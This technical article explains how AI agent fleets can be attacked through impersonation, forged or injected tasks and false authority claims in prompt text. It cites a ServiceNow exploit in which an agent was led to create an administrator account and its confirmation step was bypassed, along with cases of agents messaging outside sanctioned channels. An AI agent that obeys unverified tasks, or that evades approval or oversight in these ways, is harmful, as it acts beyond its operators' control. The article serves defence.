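# Agent impersonation and unauthorized task creation under weak machine authentication

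## Agents, tasks and the two failures

An AI agent is a running program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, for example by editing files or querying a database. Some organisations run many agents as a fleet, in which the agents pass work to each other. An agent that is allowed to create work for others is a planner, and an agent that receives and does that work is a worker. A task is a message requesting work from a worker, and it has contents, a sender and an addressee.

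A worker acts on the tasks it receives. If it cannot reliably check who sent them, another program can pose as the planner or add tasks of its own, and the fleet will carry out those tasks with whatever access it has. Machine authentication is the set of checks programs use to establish each other's identity when no person is there to type a password. False senders were a problem long before language models, and most of the remedies come from ordinary computer security. Language models add a new difficulty because they read instructions as prose and may accept a claim in that prose as proof.

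### How one agent gives work to another

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried two ways of dividing work among agents, both described in Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. At first all agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, in which each agent claimed a task and locked it so that no other agent could take it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Cursor then split the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers picked up the tasks and finished them, and a judge agent decided after each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers ran at once, and in about a week the agents wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser. Fortune (2026) reported on the experiment that January.

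Two details that Lin presents as engineering matters also bear on security. The lock was a rule that agents could ignore, so any agent with access to the file could rewrite the list of work. In the later design, workers do not coordinate with each other or consider the wider project. This makes them efficient, but it also leaves them little context for recognizing a strange task.

Planners often send tasks to workers through a queue, a service that stores messages until a receiver takes them. A scheduler decides which worker gets which task and when, so the planner need not know which worker will do the job. The worker connects to the queue, not to the planner, so even with a perfectly secure connection it can verify only that it has reached the right queue.

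Agents from different makers need a common format to exchange tasks. Google released one such format, the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the protocol's parts. Each agent publishes a card that lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Each task has an identifier, a history and one of nine states, such as submitted, working, completed or rejected. The protocol keeps an agent's tools, memory, model and plans hidden from other agents. An agent therefore cannot inspect another to confirm that it is the right one, and has to rely on the messages it receives and whatever proof of identity comes with them.

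In a hypothetical fleet about the size of Cursor's, one planner creates 30 tasks a minute for 200 workers through a single queue. The workers maintain a company's software by editing code, running tests and putting finished changes on live servers. At 1,800 tasks an hour, or 43,200 a day, each worker gets a new task every six or seven minutes on average. If an intruder adds one task an hour, only one task in 1,801 is the intruder's. Nobody reads that many tasks, so software has to decide which to accept.

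### Impersonation and unauthorized task creation

Impersonation is posing as another agent without the right to do so. The older security term is masquerading, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, applies to any unauthorized entity that gets into a system or does harm by posing as an authorized one. Unauthorized task creation is getting a task accepted that its true creator, who may not be the one named on it, had no right to create.

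The two often come together, as when a script puts a task in the queue under the planner's name. But either can happen alone.

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a Microsoft AI Red Team paper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes a hypothetical case of impersonation alone. An attacker adds an agent named "security_agent" to a system that already has an agent with that name, and the workflow passes work to the impostor. The impostor creates no tasks itself, but it can read the contents of tasks that the rest of the system properly created, or return a false result.

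*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,890 tasks to measure how far a label can steer work, and applies it to 16 agent systems. In each system, an orchestrator, a planner that chooses among subagents, relies on the identities they display. Swapping the labels that name the subagents' model families, without changing the models themselves, led the orchestrator to obtain the risky response nearly three times as often. This result comes from a benchmark rather than an attack on a live fleet, but it separates the effect of the name from the effect of the model.

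Unauthorized task creation can occur without impersonation. In the example fleet, worker 17 needs write access to the queue to report its results. Suppose the same permission also lets it add tasks. Worker 17 then uses its own name and valid credential to add a task to put untested code on the live servers, and another worker, also under its own name, carries it out.

### The tools for proving who sent a task

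Authentication establishes who sent a message or opened a connection, and authorization decides whether that sender may do what it asks. Worker 17 passes authentication but should fail authorization. Authorization also depends on authentication, because a rule that only the planner may order changes to live servers is only as reliable as the check that tells the planner from everyone else.

A credential is whatever a program presents or uses to prove its identity. The simplest is a shared secret, a string that both sides know and nobody else should. A program can use it as a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who holds a copy. In an example Ghumare gives from A2A, when a task changes state, the agent working on it can send a notice to a web address the client has registered, with a bearer token in the message header. Anyone who finds that token in a log file can send an equally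 convincing notice. The protocol also requires the receiver to check that the notice concerns a task it created.

A message authentication code (MAC) uses the shared secret without sending it. The sender feeds the secret key and the task into a fixed algorithm and gets a short tag:

tag = MAC(key, task)

The sender computes a tag from the task and a secret key, then sends the task and the tag. The receiver, who has the same key, recomputes the tag and compares it with the one received. If anyone has changed the task, the tags differ, and nobody can feasibly compute the right tag for a new task without the key. NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* describes this as a checksum that detects both accidental and intentional changes. Unlike a bearer token, the key is not sent with the task, so an eavesdropper who reads a thousand tasks and their tags still does not have it.

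This scheme is weak because any program that can check a tag can also make one. If the planner and its 200 workers share one key, any of those 201 programs can produce a valid planner's task, and nobody can tell from the tag which one did. If each worker had its own key, only that worker and the planner would hold it. But the planner would then need to identify the worker when it writes each task, and the queue exists to make that unnecessary.

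A digital signature removes this difficulty by using a pair of keys. According to NIST's *digital signature*, the private key signs the data and the public key verifies the signature. *Message Authentication*, from the American non-profit MITRE, gives the steps. The sender computes a hash, which is a short digest of the message, and applies the private key to it. The recipient uses the public key to recover the hash, computes a new one from the message that arrived, and compares the two. Sender and recipient need no shared secret, according to IEEE's *Message authentication*. In the example fleet, only the planner holds the private key. All 200 workers hold the public key, which lets them verify every task but not forge one. A signature also provides non-repudiation, which means the signer cannot plausibly deny the message later, since nobody else should have had the key.

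A worker also needs to know that a public key belongs to the planner. It can check this with a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name until a set date. The service that signs the certificate is the issuer. A worker that holds the issuer's public key can check any certificate from that issuer, so it does not need a list of every agent's key. However, the whole fleet then depends on the issuer signing only true statements.

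### Four ways a false task gets accepted

Often the queue accepts messages from any program that can reach it, and the workers take them without checking who sent them. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that messages between agents typically lack cryptographic authentication. Agents often rely instead on the conversation so far and on descriptions of each other's roles. Ghumare's guide shows how such a gap can arise. It describes an agent's protocol endpoint as authenticated, but its sample JavaScript server starts with the no-authentication option. This is harmless on a developer's own machine but not if somebody copies the sample into a live system.

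An attacker can also steal a credential. The checks then work as designed but accept the thief's messages, because a signature made with the planner's private key is valid whoever makes it. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) names insecure proxies and leaked tokens as routes to impersonation in systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the usual standard for connecting models to tools. Within a week of the launch of the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking keys and other credentials, according to Microsoft's June 2026 post *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*. The post does not give the number of those that would have let a thief assign tasks to an agent.

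A rogue process may also have a genuine identity with too much authority. A rogue process is a program inside the organisation's systems that acts outside what it was deployed to do, and worker 17 is one. A programming error, an attacker's code or prompt injection could have made it rogue. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as data and then follows as an instruction. Worker 17 is not impersonating anyone, so stronger authentication would not help and would only confirm, with more certainty, that the task came from worker 17.

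Finally, the worker may accept as fact a statement in the task's text that the task comes from the planner or that an administrator has approved it. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for attacks on multi-agent systems, tests this with an impersonation attack that adds a phrase to the user's request attributing it to an authority such as the admin. The attack involves no credential, false or stolen. A sender with few rights may even use a well-authenticated connection and claim greater rights in the text of the message. Chhabra and colleagues cite a study by Lupinacci and colleagues in which 94.4% of the agents were vulnerable to prompt injection and all were vulnerable to exploits of the trust between agents.

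### How Microsoft's red team classed these attacks

Microsoft's AI Red Team published its taxonomy in April 2025. According to Microsoft, the taxonomy draws on failures from the company's own red teaming, reviews by its other teams, and interviews with outside practitioners. Three of the categories are closely related.

| Category | What the attacker does | Scenario in the taxonomy | Counterpart in the example fleet |
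|---|---|---|---|
| Agent compromise | Gives an existing agent new instructions or a new model | A prompt gets past an agent's safeguards and makes it refuse all later requests | Worker 17 follows an attacker's orders under its own name |
| Agent injection | Adds a new malicious agent | Ten new agents vote alike and swing a system that decides by consensus | An attacker registers a worker 201 |
| Agent impersonation | Adds a new agent that the others accept as an existing one | A second "security_agent" receives the first one's work | A second "planner" writes to the queue |

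Separating the two failures is useful because they need different defences. Identity checks expose the second planner, but they don't stop worker 17, whose identity is real. They stop worker 201 only if someone controls who may join the fleet.

The 2025 definition of impersonation fits the example fleet badly because it requires a new agent inside the system. A person with the planner's stolen key and a short script can pose as the planner without adding an agent. Bryan and colleagues also judge that impersonation is likely to do less damage than compromise. That seems right if the impostor poses as one of the 200 workers, but it is hard to accept if the impostor poses as the planner, since all 200 workers then take its orders. Unauthorized task creation has no category of its own. The nearest is agent flow manipulation, in which an attacker redirects a workflow or ends it early.

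Microsoft describes the first version as largely forward-looking and the June 2026 update as the product of twelve months of red-team work against deployed systems. The update adds seven categories, of which one, inter-agent trust escalation, is relevant here. The other six concern matters such as malicious plugins, hidden text on screens that agents read, and agents that disclose their own architecture. In inter-agent trust escalation, a compromised agent claims a false identity, or more permissions than it has, and an orchestrator accepts the claim without checking it independently. So the impostor no longer has to be a new agent, and it can now lie about its authority as well as its identity. Microsoft compares this to the confused deputy, the classic case in which someone tricks a program with legitimate powers into using them. An attacker can trick an agent this way with ordinary language.

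The advice on identity also became stricter. In 2025 Bryan and colleagues wrote that each agent should ideally have a unique identifier. But an identifier is only a name, which an attacker can copy, as in their "security_agent" example. The 2026 post tells operators to reject any role that an agent merely claims for itself and to verify identity "cryptographically, not positionally", which means that an agent's place in the workflow is not evidence of who it is.

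How often attackers impersonate agents is unknown. Microsoft's testers bypassed human approval at "very high frequency" and found prompt injection and memory poisoning at "high frequency", but the post gives no frequency for impersonation or trust escalation. The research literature doesn't settle the question either. The taxonomy that Hossain and colleagues drew from their 85 papers lists only two studies under agent impersonation.

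## Finding every route by which a task can reach the fleet

A route is any place where a person or program can write an instruction that a worker will later carry out. Engineers can build sender checks only on the routes they know about. In the example fleet, the obvious route is the planner's queue. As the fleet grows, an engineer adds a web page for entering tasks by hand, the support team connects its chat channel, and a recovery script refills the queue from a database after crashes. All of these routes give work to the same workers, and each may have a different check or none.

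### Making the inventory

It is safer to list routes by tracing backwards from the workers than by reading design documents, which describe only what somebody intended. A route may exist that nobody designed. According to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI meant to keep some agents isolated, but in July 2026 they exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

1. Find the code in each worker that hands a new task to the language model, and list everything that calls it.
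2. Follow each caller's input back to the place where something outside the worker writes it. That place may be a network interface, a queue, a database table, a scheduled job, a chat channel or a mailbox.
3. Scan the fleet's machines from outside for open ports, which are the numbered points where programs accept connections, and account for every one.
4. For each route, read the permission list and record who can write there, including people and programs that have no reason to.
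5. Record what proves the writer's identity and which workers obey.
6. Check where those workers can write in turn. A worker that obeys one route and can write to another joins the two.

Reading the code reveals routes that need no open port, such as a mailbox that a worker checks every minute, while scanning reveals programs that nobody on the team remembers installing. Operators often cannot read the code of software they bought, so they have to ask the vendor and test it from outside.

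The inventory needs more than one line per product. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) describes a flaw in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests from a company's programs to language models. Two of its functions let a user preview a tool server before saving the server's settings. Those settings could include a command, which the gateway ran during the preview. The gateway checked that the caller had a valid key but not the caller's role, so anyone with a low-privilege key could run commands on the machine. An inventory with a single entry for LiteLLM, and "valid key" as the proof of identity, would have looked acceptable despite this flaw. In June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that attackers were exploiting it. The repaired version restricts both functions to administrators.

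The same thing happened in Marimo, a notebook program for writing and running code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* reports that the program's terminal connection skipped the authentication check that Marimo applied to its other connections of the same type. Anyone who opened that connection could run commands on the machine without a credential.

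A single interface sometimes needs several entries in the inventory. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads computing work over many machines. In versions up to 2.53.0, its web dashboard blocked browser requests to create or change things but allowed requests to delete them, according to *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source flaws. A hostile web page that could reach the dashboard could therefore delete jobs. Deleting a job doesn't create a false task, but an inventory that recorded "browser requests blocked" would have been wrong.

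Old copies of software also belong on the list, because a machine started from last year's image can bring back an interface that the team closed months ago. Saglam (2026), writing for Ray's developer Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, tells Ray users to check pinned software versions, base images, build server images, and long-lived notebooks.

### The routes into the example fleet

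Suppose the operators of the example fleet follow these steps and find seven routes.

| Route | Who can write to it | What proves the writer's identity | Which workers obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task queue | The planner, the scheduler and, through the permission for reporting results, all 200 workers | Each program's own credential for the queue, but nothing ties it to the sender named in the task | All 200 |
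| Web page for adding tasks by hand | Any machine on the internal network | Nothing | All 200 |
| Database table from which a script refills the queue after a crash | The scheduler, the recovery script, a backup program and three administrators | One database password that they all share | All 200 |
| Nightly scheduled job that orders a full test run | The 60 engineers who can edit the schedule file | The engineer's login when editing the file, and nothing when the job runs | The 20 that run nightly tests |
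| Chat channel for urgent fixes | Every employee and the program that connects the chat service | The account name that the chat service passes on | The 10 on call |
| Mailbox for bug reports | Anyone with an email address | Nothing, since the worker does not check the sender's address | The 5 that sort reports |
| Preview interface left over from development | Anyone who holds any of the fleet's credentials | A valid credential, whatever its holder's role | Worker 1 |

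The operators might have planned to begin by making the planner sign its tasks. That would be worth doing, but it would not stop anyone on the internal network from using the web page if the workers went on accepting unsigned tasks from there. An attacker needs only one route and can choose the easiest:

effort to reach a worker = the smallest effort over all the routes that the worker obeys

The fleet is only as well protected as its weakest route. If an attacker would need a year to forge a task in the queue but a minute to create one through the web page, an attack takes a minute, and making the queue ten times harder to attack doesn't change that. An attacker's effort also includes the time needed to find a route, so an obscure route is somewhat safer than a well-known one, though automated scanning makes this advantage small.

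The last column of the table understates the danger of some routes because it counts only the workers each route reaches directly. The five workers that read the mailbox have the same queue permission as worker 17. If a stranger persuades one of them by email to add a task, the stranger has reached all 200 workers. The preview interface has the same problem, since worker 1 can also write to the queue.

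For each row, the operators can remove the route, give it a proper check, or send it through a point that already has one. Removal usually takes the least work. Nobody needs the preview interface any more, and the recovery script could ask the planner to create the lost tasks again instead of copying them from a table. If several routes have to stay, a check in the worker covers every route that leads to it. ServiceNow had put a good check at the entrance to one interface, but a check there covers only the callers who use that entrance.

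### The ServiceNow flaw

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for IT support and other internal services. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows fixed workflows, such as resetting a password or filing a support ticket. Employees can also use the chatbot from programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, which connect to it through the Virtual Agent API. In October 2025 Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni reported a flaw (CVE-2025-12420) that let a stranger use this API to run a customer's AI agents in an administrator's name.

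The chat interface has to identify both the connecting program and the person using it. In these integrations, the program authenticated with a fixed secret. An auto-linking feature then matched the person to a ServiceNow account, and every later action ran with that account's permissions.

When ServiceNow extended the chat interface to AI agents, it added new integration settings with two faults. The settings came with the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it from one system could use it on any other where the settings were active. Auto-linking also required only an email address, not a second proof such as a code from the account holder's phone. The system therefore treated anyone with the secret and an administrator's email address as that administrator.

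AppOmni judged that these faults did limited harm on their own. An attacker could message support staff under a false name, but the reply went to a preset address that the attacker did not control.

The larger danger came from the way ServiceNow had added the A2A protocol. Its A2A interface required callers to have a ServiceNow account, and Costello found no way around that requirement. The interface rewrote each request into the chatbot's format and put it in the chatbot's queue, and an internal workflow then started the agent. The older chat interface could reach the same workflow, so a caller whom the A2A interface would have turned away could run the same agents through chat.

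Customers would have had trouble finding this route. Costello found that an agent could run outside testing if it was active and the calling user had the necessary permissions. The common understanding was that someone first had to deploy it to a channel with the AI feature switched on. Customers also could not open the internal workflow in ServiceNow's design tool, and parts of the code were hidden from them. A customer who built an inventory from the settings pages would have listed only the A2A interface.

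In his demonstration, Costello used an agent that ServiceNow installed for every customer and that could create records in any table. Starting without a login, he had the agent create a user account and give it the administrator role. He then reset the account's password and logged in. The agent was set to ask for confirmation before creating each record, but the confirmation came through the same chat interface, so he could supply it under the same false identity. Human approval adds little protection if it can come through a channel that doesn't verify who is approving.

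The official description is more cautious. According to *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow rated the severity 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni sells a product that protects ServiceNow agents, so it benefits if the flaw sounds serious, but ServiceNow's own rating supports the main finding.

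AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October. The public database entry followed on 12 January 2026. ServiceNow's immediate fix was to replace the shared secret and remove the agent used in the demonstration. It also released corrected versions for customers who run the software themselves. AppOmni writes that customers on ServiceNow's own cloud don't need to do anything. However, TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* quotes an advisory that refers only to "the majority of hosted instances", so a customer with an unusual hosted setup should check the installed version.

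Costello calls these measures point-in-time fixes, since a customer could build an equally powerful agent or an integration with equally weak checks. He recommends a second proof of identity for account linking, a review before any new agent goes live, and regular removal of unused agents. ServiceNow can list agents idle for more than 90 days. These are easy to leave off an inventory because they aren't doing any work, but in this case an idle agent could still carry out tasks sent to it.

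Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports no known exploitation, and the copy of the official record at GCVE, another vulnerability database, lists exploitation as "none". However, Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs do not show whether the person who started a conversation was an impostor, so an earlier attack could look like an administrator's ordinary request.

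### ShadowRay

Attackers exploited an open route into Ray clusters, which are groups of machines that share work. A cluster's job interface runs submitted programs on those machines, and for years it accepted them from anyone who could connect to it. Ray's workers are ordinary programs, not agents with a language model, but a Ray job plays the same part as an agent's task.

In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported a campaign against Ray clusters and named it ShadowRay. The attacks had begun in September 2023, according to BeyondMachines. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) write in *ShadowRay 2.0* that attackers had compromised thousands of servers. The attackers used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency and stole secrets and data from AI systems running there.

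In early November 2025, Oligo found a second campaign by different attackers, which it named ShadowRay 2.0 and which may have been active since September 2024. The attackers automatically scanned the internet for job interfaces that would run their programs. Once they could submit jobs to a cluster, they needed no further break-in to run their software on every machine in it, because Ray's own scheduler distributes work across the cluster. When the code-hosting site GitLab removed the account they used to deliver their software, they moved to GitHub within days.

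By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. This growth came after public warnings about the flaw. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that only a portion of the servers were vulnerable or already compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

### Can the network provide the protection?

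Ray's maintainers dispute that the open job interface is a flaw. Ray's *Security* says operators must enforce security and isolation outside the cluster, because Ray is designed to run whatever code it receives and cannot distinguish an experiment from an attack. Operators should therefore put the cluster on a controlled network and let only trusted people and programs connect.

This is a serious argument because a network boundary protects every program behind it, including those with undiscovered flaws, and a login check in Ray would not make the submitted code any safer. The maintainers also stated the requirement openly, and an operator who followed it would have kept out the attackers who were scanning the internet.

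Lumelsky and Elbaz reply that many operators do not follow that guidance, and the number of exposed servers supports their claim. Because Ray's maintainers called the open interface a design choice, they never directly patched the flaw, so a team that relies on updates to keep its software safe would have had no corrected version to install.

The public vulnerability records show the same disagreement. In November 2025 Ray 2.52.0 introduced a built-in token check but left it off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rated that default as a flaw with a severity of 9.3. In December the organisation that had assigned the flaw a CVE number withdrew the number. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351*, it did so because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and the number conflicted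 with the one for the original flaw. The withdrawal did not make open clusters any safer.

A second objection applies even to operators who do everything the maintainers ask. A boundary doesn't stop requests from machines inside it, and one of those is usually a developer's laptop with a web browser. Saglam describes a flaw in Ray versions before 2.52.0 that let a malicious web page submit commands to Ray on the developer's own machine. The developer only had to visit the page. Ray tried to recognise browser requests by a label that some browsers let web pages change. CISA added this flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave US federal agencies three days to deal with it.

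In his advice to Ray users, Saglam acknowledges that every host and service inside the boundary is "in effect, authorized to submit work to the cluster". This is the decisive weakness for a fleet of agents, because a rogue process is already inside the boundary. In the example fleet, worker 17 can open the web page for adding tasks as easily as any engineer can.

An intruder can also reach a task system in stages. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent* describes how attackers broke out of the isolated area of a build server and took a credential that the server used for internal systems. The credential failed on several of those systems but gave the attackers access to Railway's internal task-management system. There they found a copy of Railway's code, which led them to further credentials. TechRadar does not report that they created any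 tasks.

Operators should still keep the network boundary, but also check each sender, as Ray's maintainers now advise. Saglam calls isolation and authentication complementary controls. Entering "internal network" in the inventory's column for proof of identity is a mistake, because it describes only where a message came from, and any program on that network could have sent it.

Ray's defaults have since moved towards authentication. Version 2.59.0, which pepy.tech's *ray* dates to 2 October 2026, turns the token check on for clusters that a program starts on its own machine. But if an operator starts a cluster with Ray's command for launching a main node and no token exists yet, the command prints a warning and starts the cluster without authentication, according to Ray's guide to tokens. Version 2.61 is to turn the check on for every cluster unless the operator disables it, and the main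 node will then not start without a token. The newest version on PyPI, the public index of Python software, is 2.60.1, so operators of larger clusters still have to switch the check on themselves.

With the check on, a stranger who finds the job interface can no longer use it. But all the machines and users of a cluster share one token, which does not expire and does not identify who submitted a job. Operators who run Ray on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, can instead grant access to each account separately. An inventory should list "shared token" and "own account" as different entries.

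### How a missed route shows

The clearest sign of an overlooked route is work that nobody ordered. The example fleet's planner can log the identifier of each task it creates. If an intruder adds one task an hour through the web page, the workers carry out 24 tasks a day that are not in the log. Comparing identifiers would expose these extra tasks, whereas comparing totals would be unreliable because a worker may repeat a failed task. The planner must be the only one able to write to the log, since otherwise the intruder can add the missing entries.

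Machines can also be busy without a matching record of work. In one cluster that Lumelsky and Elbaz examined, software was using 23.9 gigabytes of memory on the graphics processors while Ray's dashboard showed those processors at 0% use. The attackers also limited themselves to about 60% of the ordinary processors' capacity, so an alarm for full load would not have gone off. Measuring load from outside the system that distributes the work helps, for example with the cloud provider's figures. The dashboard's job history did list the attackers' jobs alongside the owners'.

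When an impostor uses a real account, the signs are in the details around the request. For the ServiceNow flaw, Costello suggested looking for administrator requests from unfamiliar network addresses and new accounts with email addresses outside the company. Administrators travel and companies hire contractors, so neither sign is proof, but the two together would justify a closer look.

The team can also look for missing routes without waiting for such signs. It can close every route on its list during a maintenance period, let the workers finish their current tasks, and watch for new ones. The example fleet's workers normally get new tasks every few minutes, so they should soon fall idle. Any task that still arrives came by an unlisted route. A short test might miss an intruder who adds one task an hour, and it will miss any route that nobody uses while it runs. The team can also close one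 route at a time and see what stops working. If a billing program fails when the team closes the recovery table, it was writing to that table, and the inventory's second column was wrong.

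## What a worker must verify before it accepts a task

Once the operators know every route into the fleet, the workers need a rule for the tasks that still arrive. "Accept only tasks from the planner" is too loose, because last week's tasks also came from the planner, and so did the tasks meant for other workers. A stricter version gives this guarantee:

Before accepting a task as coming from a particular planner, a worker must verify that the planner created the task recently, with the contents the worker received, and for that worker. It must also verify that it has not already accepted the task.

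Suppose the planner tells worker 80 to deploy build 512 of a program to the live servers. If nothing protected the task's contents, an intruder could change 512 to 498. If the task named no addressee, worker 17 could pass it to a worker that manages a different program. An intruder could also delay delivery of the task until the company had withdrawn build 512 over a security flaw. If workers accepted the same task more than once, the intruder could reinstall the faulty build every time the engineers removed it.

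The guarantee does not establish that the planner was authorized to order the change. It also protects only the workers, so the planner needs a similar check on the results it receives. Without one, an impostor like the second "security_agent" in Microsoft's taxonomy could pose as a worker and reply to the planner.

### Lowe's levels of authentication

Computer scientists have long used "authentication" for proofs of very different strength. Gavin Lowe sorted them into four levels in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (1997). A protocol is a fixed sequence of messages between programs, and Lowe's definitions concern its runs. In the example fleet, a run is the creation and acceptance of one task.

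| Level | What holds when a worker accepts a task as the planner's | What an intruder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | The planner has run the protocol at some time, with somebody | Write the whole task, even if the planner has only ever dealt with other workers |
| Weak agreement | The planner has run the protocol with this worker | Change the contents |
| Non-injective agreement | The planner created a task with these contents for this worker | Deliver the same task a hundred times |
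| Injective agreement | Each accepted task matches a different task that the planner created | Hold a task back and deliver it for the first time a month later |

In mathematics, a matching is "injective" if no two items share a partner. None of the four levels limits age, so the guarantee is injective agreement with an added requirement of recency.

Home-made checks often establish only the properties near the top of the table. A worker that checks the planner's status page before obeying a task establishes that the planner is running (aliveness) and little else.

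### An impostor behind sound encryption

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol in 1978 that lets two programs prove their identities to each other with public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with a program's public key, but only that program can read it. Four of the protocol's seven messages fetch public keys from a server, and the other three authenticate the programs.

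Let E17(x) mean x encrypted for worker 17, and EP(x) mean x encrypted for the planner. The protocol also uses nonces, random numbers that a program generates for a single run. If the planner wants to open a session with worker 17, the messages are:

1. planner → worker 17: E17(n1, "planner")
2. worker 17 → planner: EP(n1, n2)
3. planner → worker 17: E17(n2)

The planner generates n1 and worker 17 generates n2. Only worker 17 can read the first message, so a reply containing n1 should come from worker 17. Only the planner can read the second message, so a reply containing n2 should come from the planner.

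The second inference is wrong, but nobody discovered this for 17 years, and in the meantime other researchers published a proof that the protocol was correct. Lowe reported the attack in 1995 and analysed it a year later in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*. He assumes an intruder who is also an ordinary user of the network with its own key, so honest programs are willing to talk to it. Worker 17 fits that description. When the planner opens a session with worker 17, worker 17 uses that session to pose as the planner to worker 80.

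| Step | Message | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | planner → worker 17: E17(n1, "planner") | Worker 17 learns n1 |
| 2 | worker 17, as the planner → worker 80: E80(n1, "planner") | Worker 80 starts a run with the supposed planner |
| 3 | worker 80 → supposed planner: EP(n1, n2) | Worker 17 intercepts the reply but cannot read it |
| 4 | worker 17 → planner: EP(n1, n2) | The planner finds n1 in the message and takes it for worker 17's reply |
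| 5 | planner → worker 17: E17(n2) | Worker 17 learns n2 |
| 6 | worker 17, as the planner → worker 80: E80(n2) | Worker 80 accepts worker 17 as the planner |

Only the planner could read the message that contained n2. But the protocol then required the planner to send n2 to the program it had opened the session with, which was worker 17, so worker 17 got n2 without anyone breaking the encryption. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, explains that people who study protocols assume perfect encryption, because no protocol could be secure without it, and look for attacks that don't require breaking it.

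On Lowe's scale, the protocol gave worker 80 aliveness, because the planner was running the protocol, but not weak agreement, because the planner was running it with worker 17. Lowe found that the protocol did correctly authenticate the program that responds, so the planner had a stronger guarantee.

The repair adds the sender's name to the second message, so worker 80 now replies with EP(n1, n2, "worker 80"). If worker 17 forwards this, the planner finds worker 80's name where it expected worker 17's, and stops. Lowe used a program called FDR to search a small system running the repaired protocol, with one honest program on each side, and found no attack. He then proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on the small one. Both results assume perfect encryption. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) later proved the repaired protocol secure against active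 attacks with real encryption methods, provided those methods are provably secure.

The same mistake is easy to make with signatures. If the planner signs a task for worker 17 but leaves out the addressee, worker 17 can pass the task to worker 80 and the signature will still be valid. An operator who assumes all attackers are outsiders would probably miss this, because only a member of the fleet would receive the task from the planner.

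### What mutual TLS proves

TLS is the standard protocol for encrypted connections on the internet. Usually only the server proves its identity, but in mutual TLS both ends do. Each sends a certificate and then uses its private key to sign a digest of the messages they have exchanged on that connection. Those messages include new random numbers from both sides, so an attacker cannot impersonate either one by replaying an earlier connection. The two programs also agree on new keys, which protect everything they send until the connection closes.

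In the example fleet, the planner sends a task to the queue over one connection, and a worker later collects it over another. The queue can verify the planner's identity on the first connection, but that connection's protection ends when the queue stores the task. Worker 17 can use its own valid certificate to store a task that names the planner as sender, and the worker that collects it cannot detect this through mutual TLS.

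The queue could instead record who handed over each task. KubeMQ's *Authentication* describes this arrangement for a message broker, a program that passes messages between others. The broker checks the caller's token, removes it, and gives the agent the caller's name in a separate header. Removing the token prevents the receiving agent from reusing it. But the agent has to trust the header, and any program that can reach the agent without going through the broker can write the same header. Mutual TLS helps by letting the agent refuse any connection that does not come from the broker.

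For a small fleet with a well-guarded broker, this may be enough, and it is less work than signing tasks. It fails if an intruder takes over the broker or can edit the messages stored in it. With signed tasks, such an intruder can drop, delay or copy the planner's tasks but cannot alter them or write new ones. Some products put proof of identity in the messages as well as the connection. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol*, which also uses a broker, includes a chain of trust built from signed tokens.

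### The signed task

The planner can attach the proof to the task by signing the task. The signature must cover every field that affects whether a worker accepts the task or how the worker carries it out.

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and format | "task, version 1" | An intruder passing off another signed message, such as a status report, as a task |
| Identifier | A random 128-bit number | A second acceptance |
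| Creator | The planner | A worker checking the signature against the wrong program's key |
| Addressee | Worker 80, or the pool of 200 workers | Delivery to somebody else |
| Creation time | 12:00:00 | A lifetime longer than the fleet allows |
| Expiry time | 12:02:00 | Late delivery |
| Contents | The instruction and a hash of each attached file | A changed order or a swapped file |

The planner may use the same key to sign several kinds of message, so each message needs a purpose field that shows the worker which kind it has received. Teams tend to forget this field because it seems to add nothing. Lecture slides from UT Austin list a related principle of protocol design, that a receiver should be able to tell which encoding a message uses.

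The hashes matter when a task refers to something outside itself. If the planner signs "apply the patch in this file" and the signature covers only the file's name, anyone who can edit the file can change what the worker does. If the signature also covers a hash of the file's contents, the worker can detect the edit. The hashes do not cover material that the worker finds during the task, such as a web page or a bug report, so prompt injection remains possible after every check has passed.

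A worker should then check the task in this order:

1. Refuse the message if it exceeds the size limit or lacks a field.
2. Look up the named creator's public key in the worker's own list of trusted keys. Ignore any key or signing method that the message proposes.
3. Verify the signature over the exact bytes received.
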